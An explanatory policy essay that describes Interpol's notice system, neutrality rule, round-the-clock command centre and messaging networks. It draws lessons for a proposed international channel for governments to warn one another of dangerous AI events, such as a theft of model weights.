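# Interpol's communication network and notice system as a model for AI alerts

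## What Interpol does and what an AI emergency channel would need

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, is an intergovernmental body through which police in 196 countries exchange information about crimes and suspects. Some of its members are hostile to one another, but Interpol says police can use it to work with their counterparts abroad even when their governments have no diplomatic relations.

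Interpol, which dates from 1923, is not a police force. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Interpol has no law enforcement agents of its own. It cannot arrest anyone, investigate a crime or bring a prosecution. Its field work is limited to occasionally sending teams to help national police with a joint operation or a large public event, according to *Information and Toolkits* by Fair Trials, a non-governmental organisation that has pressed Interpol for stricter checks on its alerts.

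The system has three parts. The General Assembly, in which every member country has a seat, meets once a year and adopts the rules. The General Secretariat runs the databases and publishes the alerts. Its permanent staff of police and civilians works under a Secretary General, with headquarters in Lyon, a second centre in Singapore and several regional offices. The third part consists of 196 national bureaus (formally National Central Bureaus), one in each member country. A secure network called I-24/7 connects the bureaus with one another and with Lyon.

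Almost everything passes through the national bureaus. If a detective in Ohio wants help from Portugal, the request goes to the American bureau, which is part of the Department of Justice in Washington, rather than to Interpol's headquarters in Lyon. The American bureau sends it to the bureau in Lisbon, and Portuguese police then do whatever Portuguese law allows. According to INTERPOL's *National Central Bureaus (NCBs)*, national police officers usually staff these offices, often in a unit close to the country's police chief, and most bureaus have the authority to start police action in their own country. These officers work for their own governments, not for Interpol. Under INTERPOL's *Rules on the Processing of Data* (2024), the bureau that enters information is responsible for its accuracy, and the country that receives it is responsible for any action it takes.

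### Notices and their colours

A notice is a request or alert that the General Secretariat publishes to all members, colour-coded by purpose. A national bureau usually requests it, but international criminal tribunals and the United Nations can too. The General Secretariat can also publish a notice on its own initiative to issue a warning or request information. Most notices are restricted to police, though the requesting country can have an extract published on Interpol's public website. The purposes below follow INTERPOL's *About Notices*.

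| Notice | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Red | Locate a person wanted for trial or to serve a sentence, and arrest that person pending extradition |
| Blue | Locate, identify or learn more about a person of interest in a criminal investigation |
| Green | Warn about the criminal activities of a person who may threaten public safety |
| Yellow | Find a missing person, or identify someone unable to identify themselves |
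| Black | Identify a dead body |
| Orange | Warn of an event, person, object or process that poses a serious and imminent threat to public safety |
| Purple | Share or seek information on criminals' methods, devices and hiding places |
| Silver | Identify and trace criminal assets |
| INTERPOL–United Nations Security Council Special Notice | Inform members that a person or entity is under UN sanctions |

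Only the General Assembly can approve a new category, and it rarely does. Silver, the first new colour in more than 20 years, began as a pilot in January 2025. INTERPOL (2026) announced on 1 December 2026 that the assembly had voted unanimously to make it permanent. The assembly can also delete categories. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules on the Processing of Data* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the assembly deleted the notice for stolen works of art, which had fallen out of use once Interpol had a public database of them.

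Unlike the other notices, Orange and Purple Notices need not concern a particular person. An Orange Notice can describe a dangerous object, and a Purple Notice can describe a new smuggling method. Both warn police without asking for an arrest. The requirements for an Orange Notice about an object or event are fairly low. A national law enforcement authority must have judged the threat imminent, and the request must contain enough detail for the alert to be useful. Countries that receive one must take "appropriate measures" under their own laws, but each country decides what those are.

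### Notice, diffusion and message

The same request can often go through Interpol in three forms. They differ in who sends the request, how widely it circulates and whether Interpol keeps a copy.

A national bureau whose police are looking for a fraud suspect can request a Red Notice from Interpol's General Secretariat, where a staff unit called the Notices and Diffusions Task Force checks the request against Interpol's rules. The General Secretariat then publishes the notice to every member, translates it into the organisation's working languages and enters it in a database that police can search. A bureau that requests a notice agrees not to restrict any other national bureau's access to the data in it, so it cannot withhold the notice from a rival.

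A diffusion is a standard form that a country's bureau sends directly to one, several or all of the other bureaus, with a copy going into an Interpol database. Diffusions serve much the same purposes as notices, from seeking an arrest to giving a warning. Interpol requires a diffusion when the bureau wants to limit who sees the request, or when the case does not justify or qualify for a notice, so a diffusion can be based on a weaker case than a notice can.

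The ordinary message is Interpol's closest equivalent to email. One bureau writes to another in free text, and the message can contain anything from a question about a passport number to a full request for an arrest. The General Secretariat may store a copy in Interpol's databases only if the sender consents, but a sender who copies in the General Secretariat is presumed to consent.

Messages make up a huge share of the traffic. Members were exchanging more than 28 million a year by 2021, according to an Interpol figure cited by Bromund and colleagues, who think it has probably grown. They also point to a weakness in oversight. Since a rule change in 2024, the General Secretariat generally cannot look into messages that nobody has sent to it, and in 2025 the assembly put a similar limit on the files commission, the independent body that hears complaints from people whose data Interpol holds.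 The commission can still examine a message if it learns of a possible violation or if a recipient authorises it. Interpol's constitution still applies to every message, but nobody outside the conversation can enforce it unless someone alerts the staff or the commission.

### What a Red Notice obliges a country to do

A Red Notice is a request to locate and provisionally arrest a person pending extradition, based on a warrant or court order from the requesting country. The offence must be a serious ordinary crime, which normally means one with a maximum sentence of at least two years for a suspect, or a prison sentence of at least six months for a convict. INTERPOL's *Red Notices* states that the notice is not an arrest warrant, that Interpol cannot compel an arrest and that each member decides what legal value to give it.

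Member countries treat Red Notices very differently. The United States does not accept a Red Notice alone as grounds for arrest, because it does not meet the requirements of the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. The U.S. Department of Justice treats a foreign Red Notice as a formal request to look out for the person and report back. Under a 2020 act, British police can arrest someone without a British warrant only if the request comes from a trusted territory specified in the act and the National Crime Agency has certified it. Many states in the Gulf and Central Asia detain the person before making further inquiries, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Back to basics part 2 what is a red notice*.

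Interpol's fact sheet *International Notices system* (2025) says that many members consider a Red Notice a valid request for provisional arrest, and that several extradition treaties, including the European Convention on Extradition, recognise Interpol as an official channel for such requests. In those countries, the legal force comes from domestic law or a treaty, and the notice triggers it.

The legal status of a Red Notice is also a poor guide to how officials treat it. Zivla (2026) finds that Red Notices often lead to arrest in practice, especially where police systems act on them automatically or nearly so. Bakst (2026) writes that even in the United States, immigration officers single out foreigners with Red Notices for detention and deportation, although the Justice Department does not regard the notice as probable cause. A notice can also harm someone who is never arrested, since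 banks, employers and visa offices check for them.

Interpol has standardised the request and left the response to each country. That is probably a large part of why states that distrust one another can all belong to it, because joining commits them to receive a lot of information but do little about it. It also means that the sender of an alert can never be sure how the countries receiving it will respond.

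### An AI emergency channel

An AI emergency channel is a proposed standing link that governments would use to warn one another of a dangerous AI event within hours. Each government would name a contact point, a national office that can send and receive messages at any time.

Suppose staff at an AI developer discover, late on a Saturday, that an intruder has copied the weights of the company's most capable model. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, and they fit in ordinary computer files. The developer has no way to disable the stolen copy. Anyone who has the files and enough suitable hardware can run the model out of the developer's sight and retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

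The developer tells its own government. By then the copy may be on a rented server in a second country, while the thieves prepare to use the model against hospitals or banks in a third. Authorities in the second country might still seize the server before anyone copies the files again, and those in the third could warn likely targets, but by Monday morning it may be too late to do either.

The warning could be short. It would have to state what the intruder took and when, what the model can do, which traces to look for and what help the sender wants. Deciding whether to send it, and to whom, would be harder. The developer may not know who the thief is. If it is the intelligence service of a country on the channel, the thief would learn from a warning to all members that the company has noticed. Members would also learn of a weakness in the company's defences, perhaps before anyone has fixed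 it. A government in this position might well prefer to send the equivalent of a diffusion to five close allies, but the country with the server might not be among them.

Interpol has dealt with versions of these difficulties for decades, with mixed results. Its history bears on five questions that the designers of an AI channel would have to answer.

1. Who is on the line? Interpol admits rivals and gives each country a single bureau. Its neutrality rule, Article 3 of its constitution, forbids activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. A theft of weights could be a police matter and a military one on the same night.

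2. Who answers at night? A network that never closes is of little use if the person who reads the warning at three in the morning cannot order anything. National bureaus can mostly call on their own police. A contact point for AI would need to reach data-centre operators and cyber defence teams, and to have some authority when it did.

3. What form does an alert take? Officials can read and translate a standard form quickly, while free text copes better with an event that nobody foresaw. The form would also have to make plain whether the sender is asking for action or only passing on information.

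4. Who checks it? Interpol keeps a Red Notice out of members' searches until the review task force has approved it. It lets them see most other notices at once, with a caution that the review is unfinished, as INTERPOL's *Compliance and review* describes. The second approach suits an emergency better, but it lets errors through, and in the first hours after a theft of weights hardly anyone outside the developer could confirm the report.

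5. What happens to a member that lies? A government could invent a theft to get a rival's data centre raided, or deny a real one to protect a favoured company. When a bureau keeps submitting improper requests, Interpol can impose corrective measures, which range from extra checks to a full suspension of the bureau's right to use the system. Suspension is an awkward penalty on a channel for emergencies, because the suspended country may be the one where the stolen copy is running.

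## The 1950 Czechoslovak fugitives and the rule against political cases

On 24 March 1950, three airliners of Czechoslovakia's state airline took off for Prague from Brno, Bratislava and Moravská Ostrava but landed at an American airbase in Erding, near Munich. According to Free Czechoslovak Air Force's *They Flew to Exile 1950* (2011), the hijackers were eight airmen who had served in Britain's Royal Air Force, and seven of them were crew on the planes. The airline was dismissing such veterans and barring them from flying, after training politically reliable replacements.

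Time magazine reported 85 passengers and crew on the three planes, and not all of them wanted to leave. On the flight from Brno, the copilot and radio operator held pistols to the captain's head for more than an hour. Prague demanded that the Americans return eight people to stand trial for kidnapping and for endangering those who had flown west unwillingly, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Prague Demands Return of Eight Who Left by Air* (1950).

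Czechoslovakia also turned to the International Criminal Police Commission, as Interpol was then called. It was a member because the communist government had kept its predecessor's seat. Bromund and Grossman (2020) write in *Protecting the U.S. Judicial System from A Politicized Interpol* that the commission published a Red Notice for the fugitives at Prague's request, although West Germany had granted them political asylum. In response, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover ordered the bureau to withdraw from the commission. Czechoslovakia and the other communist members also left during the dispute that followed, in 1951 and 1952.

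Accounts of the case differ, though they probably describe the same escape. Bromund and Grossman count ten hijackers and one plane, Time and the Free Czechoslovak Air Force site both report three planes, and Prague's protest notes concerned eight people. The Red Notice is less well documented than the escape. Interpol's guide to the neutrality rule, the *Repository of Practice* (2024), mentions only that "some accounts" trace the rule to a case in which a country used the network to pursue people for illegal emigration.

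The FBI had broken with the commission once before. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Nazis deposed the commission's president, Michael Skubl, and took control of the organisation, then based in Vienna. According to INTERPOL's *Our history*, the headquarters moved to Berlin in 1941. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Nazi security police, was one of the wartime presidents. Deflem (2002) argues that the takeover was a well-directed strategy consistent with the wider goals of Nazi rule, especially in foreign policy. The FBI cut off contact only three days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. It rejoined after the war, but according to Bromund and Grossman it ignored everything the commission passed on from communist members.

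### From recommendation to constitution

The ban on political cases is older than the 1956 constitution, which Bromund and Grossman present as a response to the loss of the United States. That loss may explain the constitution's timing, but the commission had already recommended in 1930 that wanted notices cover only crimes with no political character. In 1948 it amended its statutes to exclude political, religious and racial matters. The ban was therefore in force when the Czechoslovak request arrived in 1950, but the commission issued the notice anyway.

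The 1948 wording did not settle how to handle a political case that also involved an ordinary crime, such as kidnapping. In 1951, the General Assembly recommended that members send no request over an offence of a "predominantly political, racial or religious character", even if the facts amounted to an ordinary crime in the requesting country. Interpol still uses this "predominance test".

The neutrality rule took its present form in Article 3 of the 1956 constitution, which made any such "intervention or activities" "strictly forbidden" and added military matters to the list. Article 2 requires Interpol to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

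Interpol's staff say the neutrality rule is meant to keep the organisation out of quarrels that would damage its work against ordinary crime, to reflect extradition law, and to protect people from persecution.

### The predominance test

The General Secretariat's staff decide what kind of case it is and leave the courts to weigh the evidence and decide whether the suspect is guilty.

They begin with the facts behind the charge, because the name of an offence can be misleading. A charge of "undermining State security" sounds political, but the suspect may have bombed a religious site and killed civilians, which Interpol would usually treat as an ordinary crime.

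Next they ask whether the offence has any ordinary criminal element. Treason, espionage, desertion, draft evasion and leaving a country illegally normally have none. Interpol calls these pure offences and generally refuses to handle them.

Most of the difficulty comes from what Interpol calls relative offences, which harm private people or property but also have a political, military, religious or racial side. Staff weigh seven factors to decide whether that side predominates.

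| Factor | How it can affect a decision |
|---|---|
| Nature of the offence | Serious violence against civilians usually outweighs a political motive |
| Status of the person | A charge of "causing mass riots" looks political if the suspect leads an opposition group and the election was contested |
| Source of the request | An international tribunal usually counts as neutral, while a country at war with the suspect's country may not |
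| Position of another national bureau or international body | A protest from the suspect's country may point to political elements in the case |
| Obligations under international law | A serving head of state has immunity from prosecution in other countries' courts |
| Implications for neutrality | Interpol may step back when two states are settling the matter between themselves |
| General context | A murder charge against an air force pilot who bombed enemy soldiers belongs to an armed conflict |

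The guide gives no formula for combining the factors, but its anonymous examples show how staff have used them. They approved a Red Notice for a former president who had awarded a contract by emergency decree, without competitive bidding, after the national bureau explained that he had personally gained from millions of dollars in excess charges. They refused one for another former president, who was accused of draining the treasury through his economic decisions. He had gained nothing personally, international lenders had supported the measures, and a coup had removed him from office. They also approved one for a protester who had set fire to someone during a political argument, because the injury was out of proportion to any political aim.

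Interpol staff can sometimes separate ordinary charges from political ones. When one country sought two people for embezzlement, illegal enrichment and illegal emigration, Interpol published the notices for the two financial offences only. It does not separate the charges when the ordinary crime served the political one, as when someone forges papers to desert.

The hijackers of 1950 might not pass this test as easily as their story suggests. Interpol would refuse a request based only on their illegal departure, but it can now treat hijacking an aircraft as an ordinary crime, and these men had threatened to kill a pilot with passengers aboard. Their asylum would protect them better, because Interpol now reads Article 2 as barring a country from using the network to pursue a refugee who has protection against that country.

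One of the guide's military examples is relevant to the theft of an AI model's weights. A country wanted a soldier for absence without leave, theft and unauthorised use of a computer. Interpol classed even the theft and the computer offence as political, because their purpose was to steal national security information. By that reasoning, a gang's theft of weights for ransom would be an ordinary case, while a theft by a foreign intelligence service could count as espionage. International agreements can change the classification, though. Interpol usually accepts cases about the illegal export of goods that can be used in nuclear weapons, because UN Security Council resolutions require states to prevent such transfers. A binding agreement on dangerous AI models might have a similar effect.

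### Terrorism, war and quarrels between members

For decades Interpol treated terrorism as political because of the perpetrators' motives and because countries could not agree on how to define it. It refused to provide information about suspects in the attack on Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics.

In 1984, the General Assembly invited national bureaus to cooperate against terrorism as far as their own laws allowed. It also decided that a political motive would no longer automatically exclude a case, particularly where the crime seriously threatened life, freedom or property. In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it also accepted charges of belonging to a terrorist organisation.

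A charge of belonging to a terrorist group requires international agreement that the group is terrorist and an active and meaningful link between the suspect and the group. The wider the agreement, the less the requesting country has to show about the suspect. For example, travelling to join Islamic State can be enough, but taking part in a protest where other people turned violent is not.

The assembly narrowed the exclusion again in 1994, when it approved cooperation with the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and opened the network to cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

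Disputes between member states remain the hardest cases. A country's refusal to act on a request does not by itself make the case political, and Interpol tells the other members about it. Interpol pays more attention when a state objects to a request about its own officials, or when a government carried out the acts. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, Interpol stopped cooperating once the two governments began to negotiate a settlement. It also refused a large set of Red Notice requests for another country's president, foreign minister and senior military officers over an attack that had killed a senior military figure. Staff called the case a political dispute between states over a military operation.

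Objections do not always succeed. Interpol accepted a wildlife-smuggling case against a senior agriculture official despite a protest from the official's government, partly because the charges rested on a widely ratified convention and partly because the protest was unlikely to start a major political crisis. The second reason is awkward for an organisation that promises equal treatment, since it seems to favour governments that can make more trouble.

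### Turkey's request for Netanyahu

In 2026 Turkey asked for a notice against Israel's serving prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Israeli forces had intercepted an aid flotilla bound for Gaza and detained its passengers, including 48 Turkish activists. Istanbul prosecutors indicted Netanyahu and 34 other Israeli officials in April, according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 14 July a court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and a second defendant, Afek Moskovitch, on a charge of genocide.

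Justice Minister Akın Gürlek announced on 21 August that Turkey was seeking Red Notices for both. In the statement quoted by Karakaş (2026), in *Adalet Bakanlığından İsrail Başbakanı Netanyahu hakkında kırmızı bülten talebi*, he described a request from the justice ministry to the interior ministry, with papers sent to the foreign ministry, but did not say whether or when the file reached Lyon. Ynetnews pointed out that the request did not mean Interpol had issued the notices. No report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026.

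The charges help Turkey's case. Interpol has allowed requests over genocide since 1994, and the two defendants also face ordinary charges, including deliberate injury, aggravated robbery and hijacking a means of transport. But Interpol staff also look at the facts behind the charges, which in this case involve an operation by a state's armed forces. Interpol once refused a request about a defence minister for ordering a military operation on the requesting country's territory, even though the minister had already left office.

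Netanyahu was in office when Turkey made the request. Interpol's guidance treats that as a reason to refuse when a politician is wanted by another country. The guidance also counts it against a request if the person acted in an official capacity, even where immunity does not apply, so Interpol could refuse the notice for Moskovitch too. Interpol also considers who is making the request. Turkey is a party to the quarrel, whereas Interpol usually considers the International Criminal Court, which issued its own warrant for Netanyahu in November 2024, to be neutral.

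The quarrel between Israel and Turkey was getting worse that week. Three days before Gürlek's announcement, Israel acknowledged bombing an airbase in Syria and said that Syria had let Turkish forces deploy there, which Turkey denied. Netanyahu's office responded to the request by calling President Erdoğan "an antisemitic dictator", according to Xinhua's *Israel denounces Türkiye as Ankara requests Interpol Red Notice for Netanyahu* (2026). A formal protest from Israel's national bureau would matter more than the insult. The positions of other bureaus have been especially relevant in genocide cases since 2010, when the assembly adopted a special procedure for such cases.

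Staff may also consider a country's earlier requests. Turkish Minute, citing the investigative website Disclose, reports that Interpol rejected 773 Red Notice requests as political over five years, all aimed at people accused of links to the Gülen movement, which Turkey blames for a failed coup in 2016. Together, the factors and precedents strongly favour refusal. Staff would be deciding only that this network is the wrong place to pursue the accusations, without judging whether they are true.

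### Who belongs and who presides

The neutrality rule cannot determine which police bodies may join Interpol. Under the organisation's constitution, "any country" may propose a police body for membership, and the General Assembly must approve it by a two-thirds majority. Members may therefore have to decide whether a territory is a country, which is the kind of question the organisation tries to avoid.

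Taiwan's police took part in Interpol until 1984, when the assembly accepted the People's Republic as China's representative. Since 2016 Taiwan has asked to attend assemblies as an observer, and Interpol has refused, citing the 1984 decision. Taiwanese police have no direct access to I-24/7 and depend on friendly countries to pass information on. An AI alert network that copied this arrangement would leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

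Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008, failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed to join Interpol in 2018, after Serbia campaigned against it. Its government retaliated the next day by raising tariffs on Serbian goods to 100 per cent. The assembly had admitted Palestine a year earlier over Israel's objections. In both cases, governments' votes on a political question decided whether a police force got access to the databases.

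The presidency has caused similar trouble. The president chairs the assembly and the executive committee but cannot simply order a Red Notice, because the Secretary General runs the daily work. The position still carries influence and prestige.

Meng Hongwei, a vice-minister in China's public security ministry, became president of Interpol in 2016. In September 2018 he disappeared on a trip to China. The Chinese authorities then announced that they were holding him on suspicion of bribery. Interpol received a letter of resignation, accepted it and chose a successor.

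Alexander Prokopchuk, a Russian interior ministry general, was a leading candidate to succeed Meng. Opponents said Russia had used Interpol to pursue the Kremlin's critics while Prokopchuk ran its national bureau. Kim Jong Yang of South Korea won instead.

In 2021 the assembly elected Ahmed Nasser al-Raisi, a general from the United Arab Emirates, as president. Two British men who said they had been tortured in Emirati custody filed complaints against him in France, where authorities opened an investigation. The UAE denied the allegations, and he served a full term until 2025.

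Article 3 restricts what Interpol does but doesn't affect how its members vote. An AI channel with a rotating chair would face the same risk, which its founders could reduce by giving the chair very little to do.

### Political cases in ordinary form

The neutrality rule works best when a case is visibly political. A government that wants to pursue a critic abroad can allege fraud instead of treason. Grossman and Magri argue in *The 2024 INTERPOL Repository of Practice* that this is now common and that the victims include businesspeople and ordinary citizens as well as dissidents. For example, someone may win an arbitration claim against a state and then face an embezzlement charge there. Interpol's staff see the request and what they can find in public sources, and these may contain nothing political.

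Grossman and Magri, both lawyers, acknowledge that the 2024 guide is a step forward. It is more than twice as long as the previous edition and covers human rights for the first time. But they find that it concentrates on politicians and dissidents and offers too few criteria for telling when a financial charge is a pretext. The guide's examples partly support this criticism. They include refusals of financial cases, but in most of these the suspect was a former minister, a party leader or someone close to one, which gave the staff a reason to look more closely.

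Jürgen Stock, then Secretary General, gave the standard defence of the rule in Glasgow in 2024. He said that neutrality allows Interpol to keep the trust of all its members, the UK Defence Journal reported. The early 1950s offer some support for this, since the row over a single political case led both the United States and the communist members to leave the commission. Israel and Turkey are still members today, as are Russia and Ukraine, but they may have other reasons to stay. Membership gives them access to useful databases and commits them to little, and a government that misuses the system has an obvious interest in keeping that access.

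Stock's defence and the lawyers' objection concern different purposes of the rule. Refusing a notice for a prime minister keeps Interpol out of a dispute between two member countries, and staff can do this with little more than public information. Protecting an unknown accountant from a false fraud charge requires facts that the requesting government has every reason to hide. A stricter membership rule would not easily solve this, because expelling a country would also cut police off from it in ordinary murder and trafficking cases. Even Bromund and Grossman, two of Interpol's sharper critics, write that if it did not exist, someone would have to invent an equivalent.

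## 11 September 2001 and the move to round-the-clock working

When Ronald Noble, an American law professor and former Treasury official, became Secretary General in November 2000, staff in Lyon went home by 6 p.m. and headquarters closed at weekends, according to *On International Cooperation and Security*, Stanford Law School's interview with him. The General Secretariat answered members' messages only in office hours, so even a request that satisfied the neutrality rule could wait until Monday. The Secretariat printed its notices on paper and sent them by post.

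Noble had seen the effects of this in 1998, when he happened to be visiting Lyon on the day terrorists bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. He later told Hastings, in the Independent interview *Ronald Noble*, that nobody gathered to decide what to do or offered any support, and that the office carried on as usual.

On 11 September 2001 Noble learned of the attack on the World Trade Center from his brother, who had seen it on television and called him. Noble thought the call should have come from a senior official in Washington or the New York police. Ten years later he still found it embarrassing that no member country had told him first.

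### Planned or improvised?

Accounts differ on whether Interpol was preparing a round-the-clock centre before the attacks. Hastings writes that it was due to open six days after them, but INTERPOL's annual report for 2001 describes it as a response to them. In *Terrorist attack of 11 September 2001* (INTERPOL, 2001), a resolution adopted in Budapest later that month, the General Assembly praised the staff for their "swift and decisive response" in establishing a permanent 24-hour service. The International Peace Institute (2012) also presents the centre as a consequence of the attacks.

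Both versions may be partly right. The annual report says the General Secretariat had already planned a wider reorganisation, which it put into effect immediately after the attacks, and the centre may have been part of that plan. The timing makes this plausible. The assembly met from 24 to 28 September, so the service was running within 17 days of the attacks, which would have been fast for an organisation of fewer than 400 people that had never opened at weekends. But the planned opening date comes from an interview with Noble, who had an interest in showing that he had seen the need before the attacks.

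The new Command and Coordination Centre spent much of its first three months looking up names for the Americans. It handled 1,500 incoming messages from 70 countries and 600 from the American bureau. National bureaus asked the centre to urgently check 30 lists, each with more than 100 names, against Interpol's criminal database. When staff compared the database with an audit report on al-Qaeda's finances, they found more than 50 matches and sent them to Washington. The centre also dealt with anthrax cases, including hoaxes.

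Noble would not have learned of the attacks any sooner if the office had been open, because no member had sent a message. The centre now partly addresses this by monitoring the news and other public sources itself, according to INTERPOL's *Communications and Database Management* (2025).

### How I-24/7 works

The centre opened before Interpol had a modern network. A planned replacement called ATLAS had stalled, mainly over how to divide responsibility between Interpol and its chosen contractor, and in 2001 staff were rethinking it before inviting new bids. Some bureaus were not yet online. A project to offer every African bureau internet access connected seven countries that year.

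I-24/7 followed in 2002 or 2003, since Interpol's own publications give both dates. Noble says that every member was connected within four years.

Interpol first installs I-24/7 in a country's national bureau. The bureau can then extend it to other authorities, such as border police, customs and immigration, and controls what each of them can use. *INTERPOL's global police communications system*, which describes the network in 2008, calls the exchange secure but does not explain how the encryption works. The safeguards it describes concern access. An officer needs authorisation to log on, and a country that opens its police databases to other members can ask to be told when those members search them.

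These controls keep outsiders off the network but protect much less against a member country. Each government chooses its own users, and once a message reaches a bureau, that country's officials can read it. A sender worried about a particular government has to leave its bureau off the list of recipients.

Users of I-24/7 can search a database or write to somebody, and a search needs nobody on duty at the other end. INTERPOL says specialist units and border officials can search from the front line without going through their national bureau. According to INTERPOL's *Rapport annuel de 2024*, its 19 databases held 151.8 million records that year, and the average response took half a second. About 133 million of those records concerned stolen or lost travel documents. Others covered wanted people, vehicles, fingerprints, faces, DNA profiles and works of art. Members made 8.1 billion searches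 that year and got 1.86 million matches, or roughly one for every 4,400 searches.

A message needs someone to read it and decide what to do, and this is where the hour matters.

### An urgent message from Sydney to Lima

Australia's national bureau in Canberra works around the clock. It handled nearly 5,000 police referrals in a year, more than 500 of them about threats to life or self-harm, according to *Increased INTERPOL Notices*, an article by the Australian law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis.

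At four o'clock on a Saturday afternoon in July, a woman tells police in Sydney that her former husband has taken their son and threatened to kill him. Father and son are on a plane that lands in Lima in four hours, and it is one in the morning in Peru.

The Sydney officer calls the bureau in Canberra. The duty officer there collects the names, passport numbers, photographs and flight number, and works out what Australia wants. Australia might ask Peruvian police to meet the plane, protect the boy and hold the father if their law allows it. Canberra then writes to the bureau in Lima over I-24/7 and copies in the Command and Coordination Centre, which would not otherwise see the message.

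At the centre, an officer assesses how urgent the message is and runs the names and passport numbers through Interpol's databases. The father may be wanted elsewhere, or be travelling on a passport reported stolen. A Spanish-speaking colleague can contact the Lima bureau to make sure it understood the request. INTERPOL's *Command and Coordination Centre* describes helping police across time zones and language barriers as part of the centre's job.

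If the father might take a connecting flight to another country, Canberra can also request a Yellow Notice for the boy. The centre can publish only urgent notices at night. Its staff apply criteria of danger, urgency and immediacy, and coordinate with the review task force. They can also have the notice translated outside office hours.

The bureau in Lima passes the request to the airport police, who decide what to do under Peruvian law. Once they have met the plane, the answer goes back through Lima and Canberra to the officer in Sydney.

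The message could get stuck at several points, and the centre can help with only some of them. It can translate, check and follow up, but it cannot order anyone to the airport or make up for a receiving bureau that has nobody on duty. Duty hours vary widely between bureaus, and LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that members endorsed revised quality standards for bureaus in December 2026.

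### Three rooms and four languages

The centre has operations rooms in Lyon, Singapore and Buenos Aires, which hand work over to one another. Because they are in different time zones, they can cover the whole day without a night shift. In the European winter, for example, staff could work from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. in Singapore, then from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Lyon, then from 1 p.m. to 9 p.m. in Buenos Aires, all in local time. Interpol's actual rota may well differ, particularly if it wants more than one room open at a time.

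Handing cases over between time zones spares staff from making decisions at four in the morning, but whoever takes over a case has to learn what colleagues on another continent have already tried and which replies are still missing. A poor handover could lose more time than a tired night shift would.

The centre works in Interpol's four official languages: Arabic, English, French and Spanish. That leaves out the main languages of several large members, including China, Russia and Brazil, whose officers have to use one of the four when they deal with the centre.

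Between emergencies, the rooms also publish Orange and Purple Notices, follow up matches from airline passenger checks, and answer members of the public. When a country asks for help after a terrorist attack or a natural disaster, the centre can send a response team. Noble said in the Stanford interview that Interpol had sent more than 20 such teams in terrorism cases since the Bali bombing of 2002.

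### From Morse code to Nexus

Interpol's predecessor was using Morse code by 1925 and later ran its own radio network. By 2001 members could send diffusions electronically, and the network divided the world into zones so that senders could choose who received them. Members sent 15,895 diffusions that year, a term that then meant requests for arrest. About half went to every zone, another 6,313 went to at least one complete zone, and 1,540, about one in ten, went only to selected countries.

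I-24/7 put messages and databases on one network, but much of the traffic was still free text that somebody had to read, sort and connect to earlier correspondence. Interpol is now replacing the messaging part with a system called Nexus. Cyril Gout, who is in charge of investigation support, described it in an interview with INTERPOL (2026).

Nexus uses structured messages with standard fields, which are meant to ensure that the sender leaves nothing out. It flags how urgent a message is, tracks whether anyone has replied and issues alerts. It can also link a message to earlier ones about the same person or case, compare it with Interpol's databases and answer some routine questions automatically. Countries will be able to extend it beyond their national bureaus to customs, financial investigators and anti-corruption agencies. Interpol is also testing language models and automatic translation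 for it.

In the Lima case, the flight number would have its own field, so a busy officer would be less likely to miss it. Officers in Canberra could also see that no reply had come and telephone while the plane was still in the air. With ordinary email, silence might mean that nobody has opened the message or that the police are already on their way.

An automatic reply could make a tracked message look dealt with when no human has seen it, so a named person would need to accept each urgent message. Senders would probably still need some free text, for example to describe what a stolen AI model can do.

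A better format also does not determine who can check the content. Interpol's rules, not its software, limit the General Secretariat's view of messages between bureaus. This limit has become a particular concern in Russia's case.

The change is taking longer than Interpol first expected. INTERPOL's *Annual Report 2023* said that countries would be able to use the first version in the first quarter of 2025. In 2026 Gout said that a first group of national bureaus had adopted it, that many more were due to follow that year, and that all 196 members were due to have it by the end of 2027. Security on Screen's *INTERPOL Heads of NCBs convene to shape global policing future* reports that faster adoption was on the agenda when the heads of the national bureaus met in 2026. Until the last bureau moves, Interpol will have to keep users of the old and new systems in touch with each other.

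### How many messages?

Gout said in the same interview that members exchange "up to 20 million messages" a day. That figure is almost certainly for database searches, not messages. INTERPOL's *A united front against transnational organized crime* gives a little over 18 million messages for the whole of 2023, or about 50,000 a day. The annual report for that year gives 20 million a day as the number of searches.

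The larger number is also hard to believe as a count of messages. Divided equally among 196 members, it would come to about 100,000 per country a day. Le360's *A look at Interpol Rabat's 2025 operations in numbers* (2026) reports that Morocco's bureau processed just over 7,100 requests in all of 2025. One request can produce many messages, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

The yearly totals are not fully consistent either. Bromund and colleagues cite more than 28 million messages for 2021, which is over 50% higher than Interpol's figure for 2023. Traffic may have fallen, or Interpol may have counted differently, since a message sent to ten bureaus could count as one message or ten. Either way, members exchange tens of millions of messages a year, while their computers make billions of searches.

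For planning an alert channel, the figure of 50,000 messages a day is more useful than the 20 million daily searches, which computers can handle. The messages average about 250 a day for each national bureau. A properly staffed office can read that many, but it could easily miss an urgent one, which is why urgency flags are useful.

### What a permanent desk costs

Interpol spent €27.5 million in 2001 and, according to INTERPOL's *Financial Report and Financial Statements 2024*, €210.8 million in 2024. The second figure includes a large amount of donor-funded work, as well as staff and buildings that members lend. The Heritage Foundation's *Interpol Needs Improved Financial Transparency to Restore Its Integrity* calculates that spending rose by 175 per cent between 2000 and 2010, so much of the growth came early. These totals cover everything from databases to training, so they don't show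 the cost of round-the-clock staffing alone.

A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works perhaps 1,600 of them after holidays, sickness and training. Keeping one seat occupied therefore takes five or six people, and two seats take about eleven. Interpol had 1,244 staff in 2024 and spent roughly €170,000 per person, including buildings, travel and projects. At that rate, a desk with two people always on duty would cost a little under €2 million a year, or about one per cent of Interpol's spending. Three rooms with specialists and speakers of four languages would cost several times as much.

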